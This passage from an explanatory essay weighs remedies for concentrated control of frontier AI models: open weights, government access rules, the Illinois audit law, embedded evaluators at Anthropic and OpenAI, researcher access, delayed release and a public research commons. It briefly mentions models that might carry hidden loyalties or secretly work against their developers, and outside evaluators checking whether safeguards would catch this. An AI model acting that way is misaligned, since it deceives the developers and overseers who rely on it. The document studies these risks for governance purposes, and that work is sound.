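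The handcuffs comparison fits surveillance, as well as research that improves with thousands of processors. It fits less well when a tenant without a lawyer wants help with a contract, since the landlord probably already has a lawyer.

### What people gain from open weights

Researchers can inspect an open-weight model much more closely than one behind an ordinary API. They can trace the calculations that lead it to refuse a request, test it without asking the developer, and repeat an experiment years later on the same model. This access would help people looking for a hidden loyalty that could assist a coup. But Özcan and colleagues note that developers often call a model open when they have withheld the training data or some of the code, so outsiders can't trace how training produced its behavior.

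Users can also adapt the model to a language or trade that its developer doesn't find profitable. In July 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, and five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. It also reported a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

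These figures show that people use open models, but not how much they benefit from them. Özcan and colleagues admit that there is little direct evidence of the economic benefits. They cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but ordinary software is an imperfect comparison because it doesn't usually need expensive processors.

Another benefit of open weights is competition. A developer with a closed model has to offer something better, and several companies can host the same open-weight model and compete on price, which lowers prices for attackers as well as other users.

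The largest open models are still expensive to run. Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 processor holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 13 processors. At roughly $25,000 each, these would cost $325,000, not including servers, electricity and staff. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would reduce the number of processors to seven, perhaps with some loss of quality.

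A university could buy or rent that much hardware. Our hospital would probably pay another company to host the model, and that company could log the hospital's requests. With open weights, the hospital could choose a host it trusted or move to another, but it still wouldn't have the billions of dollars needed to train the next frontier model.

### Bostrom on openness and the race

In his 2017 paper, Bostrom uses "openness" mostly to mean publishing source code and scientific ideas promptly. In the near term, this lets more people use existing techniques at little cost. His long-term analysis concerns AI at or above the human level. It covers the control problem, which is how to build a system that does what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get whoever controls the system to use it for the common good.

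If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can stay close to the leader. The leader then risks losing its lead if it slows down. Bostrom imagines a safety method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead could finish this work and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind any rival that skipped it. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the safety method.

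A tighter race to develop advanced AI makes it harder for one group to monopolise the benefits. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom finds this effect attractive, but he thinks the political effects of a tighter race are probably bad overall for existential risk, the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. He fears that many independent powers would fail to coordinate. If some future technology made attack much easier than defence, one of them would eventually use it.

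Openness could also change which groups are powerful. When ideas are shared openly, owning computers matters more, which favours governments and rich companies. But if the last obstacle is a single clever idea, sharing everything else gives a small team a better chance of finding it first. Bostrom does not claim to know which will happen.

A rival can use published weights, fine-tune them, and train another model on their outputs, but the weights don't show how to build a better model. Publishing them therefore probably tightens the race less than publishing the full method would. The race between the leading developers was also close by 2026 without much openness, so Bostrom's argument is a weaker reason for them to keep secrets than it would be for a developer with a year's lead.

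He is much more positive about other kinds of openness. He sees sharing safety methods and being open about a project's goals as good, whether one cares mostly about people alive today or gives future generations equal weight. Even a careless rival can use a published safety method, and competitors have less reason to rush if they expect to share in the benefits when someone else wins. Openness about capabilities is more mixed, since it helps society prepare but may encourage rivals and help a government see when to seize a project.

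Bostrom also suggests that outsiders may help a developer more with safety than with technical progress. A team soon finds out if its model performs badly, but it can wrongly believe for years that the model is safe. This is a reason to let outsiders examine a model even if the developer keeps the weights.

### Rules set by governments

Shevlane compares public rules on access to AI models with rules on alcohol sales, where the government sets the minimum age and shops have to obey it. A government, or an independent civil society body, could set standards for which abilities developers offer and to whom.

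If a developer gives one software company access to a model for finding software flaws, a rule could require it to offer access on the same terms to every supplier of hospital software that passes a security check. A company that makes a hospital's appointment system could then apply, and appeal if the developer refused. The model would stay behind the API and still be monitored, but each additional customer would be another account for criminals to steal or rent.

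The US government's actions in 2026 were much cruder. The order on foreign access and the customer-by-customer approval of GPT-5.6 let officials decide who could use a model but gave customers no published criteria to meet. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, is voluntary and covers their internal controls and outside checks, not who gets access.

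The European Union has firmer powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access through an API or to the source code. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would not reach copies that people had already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues report that the voluntary code written to help companies comply focuses on safeguards and documentation before release, because open-weight models are hard to monitor afterwards.

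These powers help officials learn what a company knows and act on it, but they don't entitle a small supplier to use the best model. A government that decided who gets access could also favour its friends or keep a model for its own hackers. Regulation therefore moves the power over access from a company to the state without removing it, though published criteria, courts and a right of appeal can limit it.

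### Audits required by law

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The law, Senate Bill 315, puts its heaviest duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 these companies must publish a framework explaining how they judge catastrophic risks, decide whether to release a model and protect unreleased weights.

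The framework must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in an internal test. The company must set up anonymous channels for employees to report concerns, and the law prohibits retaliation against them.

The public will see redacted summaries of the audits. The full reports will go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports penalties of up to $3 million per violation. Each penalty would be at most 0.6% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the main duties, so the embarrassment of a bad audit may deter more than the fine.

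The auditors will mainly check whether a company follows a framework it wrote itself. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, but a company could probably set lenient thresholds and pass. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements because there were no national standards or certifications. That is a reasonable objection to starting audits without standards, and a good reason to write them before 2028.

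OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that a coalition of start-ups called the audits an "expensive requirement" for small firms. However, the revenue threshold exempts nearly all such firms. Jon Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania thought the requirements were modest for a technology that its makers couldn't reliably predict or control.

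### Evaluators inside the company

An outside tester with an API account sees only how the model answers. Someone working inside the company can also examine its training records, look for unreported incidents and ask employees what worries them. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators this kind of access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It instead lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions, beginning in October with a team from METR. Outsiders can then check a claim of danger without publishing the dangerous details.

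According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators get less. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

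OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four may receive source code, training data and versions of models saved during training, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Six people at Apollo have four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

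In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments and the choice of assessors, but thinks they fall well short of what Sam Altman promised.

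Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree. Altman had spoken of "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the original promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such evaluations, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more people.

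The limits on conversations with employees matter because an employee may know about a problem that isn't written down anywhere. Assessors with source code and training data can learn a great deal about the model but may learn much less about how the company makes decisions.

Evaluators may also depend on the company they are judging. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A public body could choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all large developers, which would reduce the conflict of interest but give that body influence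 over the results.

Evaluators can do little about a provider's ability to see what its users do. METR can't see customer data at Anthropic, which protects customers' privacy but means METR couldn't settle a complaint like Buckmaster's by searching their conversations. A different auditor could examine records of which employees opened which logs, and why, without reading the logs. Anthropic already promises to keep such records for its safety logs.

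### Access for independent researchers

Embedded evaluators work on questions they have agreed on with the company. A university scientist may want to study something the company has overlooked or would rather ignore. Shevlane suggests that governments could require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access to study a model's inner workings, without handing over the weights.

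The National Deep Inference Fabric, a Northeastern University project funded by the US National Science Foundation, offers something similar for open-weight models. It runs large models on shared computers, and researchers send in programs that examine or change the models' internal calculations. Closed developers could offer such a service, but they would have to limit what it returned, since enough detail about the calculations could help someone copy the model. Goodfire's work at OpenAI lets one outside company study a closed model closely, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

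This kind of access adds little to misuse, because the weights stay with the developer, who can check each program. Researchers might discover new ways past the safeguards, but they could report these privately first. Someone still has to choose the researchers, and a scientist who has criticised the company should be able to apply to a university panel or a public agency.

Verified researchers could instead download the weights. Meta tried this in February 2023 with LLaMA, a language model it offered to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online, where anyone could copy them. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients, even if each is careful. If each independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and about 63% with a hundred.

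Verified downloads therefore make more sense for datasets and models whose leak would be unfortunate but not disastrous. When a leak could be a disaster, researchers could work in a few secure rooms, as they already do with confidential census records. This would give them nearly everything a download provides except the right to take the weights home, but it would be slow and would exclude many people who live far away.

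### Release after a delay

A developer could keep its best model behind an API and publish the weights later. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-2. xAI published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, about a year after launching the model. Z.ai waited much less time, testing GLM-5.3 privately for two weeks before releasing it.

The effect on misuse depends on how the delay compares with the time open-weight models take to catch up. If rivals publish an equally capable model after four to seven months, a developer that waits a year to release its own will probably add little to what either criminals or the hospital can already do. The main benefits are that outsiders can inspect a model many people have relied on, and businesses can keep using it after the provider retires it.

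Delayed release barely reduces a developer's exclusive use of its newest model. A developer that produces a new generation every six months and publishes each one after a year always has a model two generations ahead of the best one it has released. A fixed timetable could also be dangerous in biology, since defences may have barely improved after a year.

Özcan and colleagues propose that, instead of following a fixed schedule, a developer could share more capable models when it had credible evidence that the risks were manageable, and restrict them otherwise. They acknowledge that there is no common standard for this, so one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A developer that judges its own evidence also keeps the power to postpone release indefinitely, perhaps for commercial reasons. An outside evaluator could make that judgement more trustworthy.

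A developer's promise to publish later is reliable only to the extent that the developer can't break it. Bostrom makes a similar point about projects that start open and plan to close when AI becomes dangerous. Keeping the option to close makes sense for safety, but it means that nobody can treat the early openness as a reliable promise to share the final benefits.

### A public research commons

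The remedies so far try to change how companies treat their models. Konwinski instead wants a publicly supported competitor, a "research commons" that would bring together scientists from universities and industry and give them frontier-scale computing power, access to the best models, and engineers to keep everything running. Governments, philanthropists and companies would contribute. In mid-2026 this was still a proposal, which researchers at a meeting called Open Frontier had resolved to pursue.

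In 2022 more than a thousand researchers set a smaller precedent for a research commons by building BLOOM, a fully open model, on a publicly owned French supercomputer. They showed that a public project could train a large model and document the process, but they did not create a lasting rival to the leading companies. Konwinski hopes that having less money than those companies would push researchers in a commons towards cheaper designs and safety questions the companies neglect.

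A commons would not have to publish everything, and Konwinski himself rejects "openness at all costs". The commons could host a dangerous model behind an API and let scientists study it that way. Shevlane imagines a shared platform that hosts models from many developers and employs experts to decide who may use which abilities, with the same standards for each. Small laboratories that can't afford to run a secure service could put their models there too.

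Whoever ran such a platform would hold many of the powers that companies hold now, including the ability to see users' requests. A public body might use those powers better, particularly if it had to publish its rules and hear appeals. But if the platform were badly protected, thieves could steal many developers' weights from one place. If the commons came close to the frontier, it would also add a competitor to the race that worries Bostrom.

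The scores in the table compare each remedy with a developer offering its model only through its own API and deciding alone who may use it. "Better" means less misuse or less power for the developer. The scores are rough judgements, based on the assumption that each remedy works about as well as its supporters could reasonably hope.

| Remedy | Misuse | Exclusive use | Exclusive knowledge | Sight of users | Choice of who benefits |
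|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Much worse: users can remove the safeguards | Much better: anyone with enough computers can run and alter the model | Better: outsiders can test it freely, but often lack the training data | Better: users can run it privately or choose a host | Better: the developer can't refuse anyone, though the cost still excludes many |
| Government rules on access | Uncertain: officials may vet users more or less strictly than the company | Little change: the developer still holds the weights | Slightly better: officials learn more, but the public may not | Little change: the provider keeps its logs, and officials may want them too | Mixed: users can appeal to published rules, but officials gain discretion |
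| Audits and embedded evaluators | Slightly better: they may find weak safeguards | Slightly better: they can report dangerous internal use but not share the model | Better: someone outside sees the evidence | Little change: METR can't see customer data at Anthropic | Little change: the developer still picks its customers |
| Researcher access without the weights | Little change: the developer can check what researchers run | Slightly better: some outsiders can study the model closely | Better: researchers can ask their own questions | Little change: their work passes through the developer's computers | Slightly better if an independent panel chooses the researchers |
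| Verified downloads | Worse: one leak is enough to make the weights public | Better, but only for approved researchers | Better: they can test the model without supervision | Better for those researchers: they can work privately | Little change unless someone else does the vetting |
| Release after a delay | Slightly worse if rivals have caught up; much worse if they haven't and defences are weak | Slightly better: the newest model stays exclusive | Slightly better: outsiders can check old models but not the newest | Slightly better: users of old models can run them privately | Slightly better: everyone eventually gets the older model |
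| Research commons | Little change if it hosts dangerous models securely; worse if it publishes them | Better: more scientists can use strong models, though perhaps not the strongest | Better: it can publish its methods and test results | Mixed: users have another provider, which can also keep logs | Better: a second body can say yes when a company says no |
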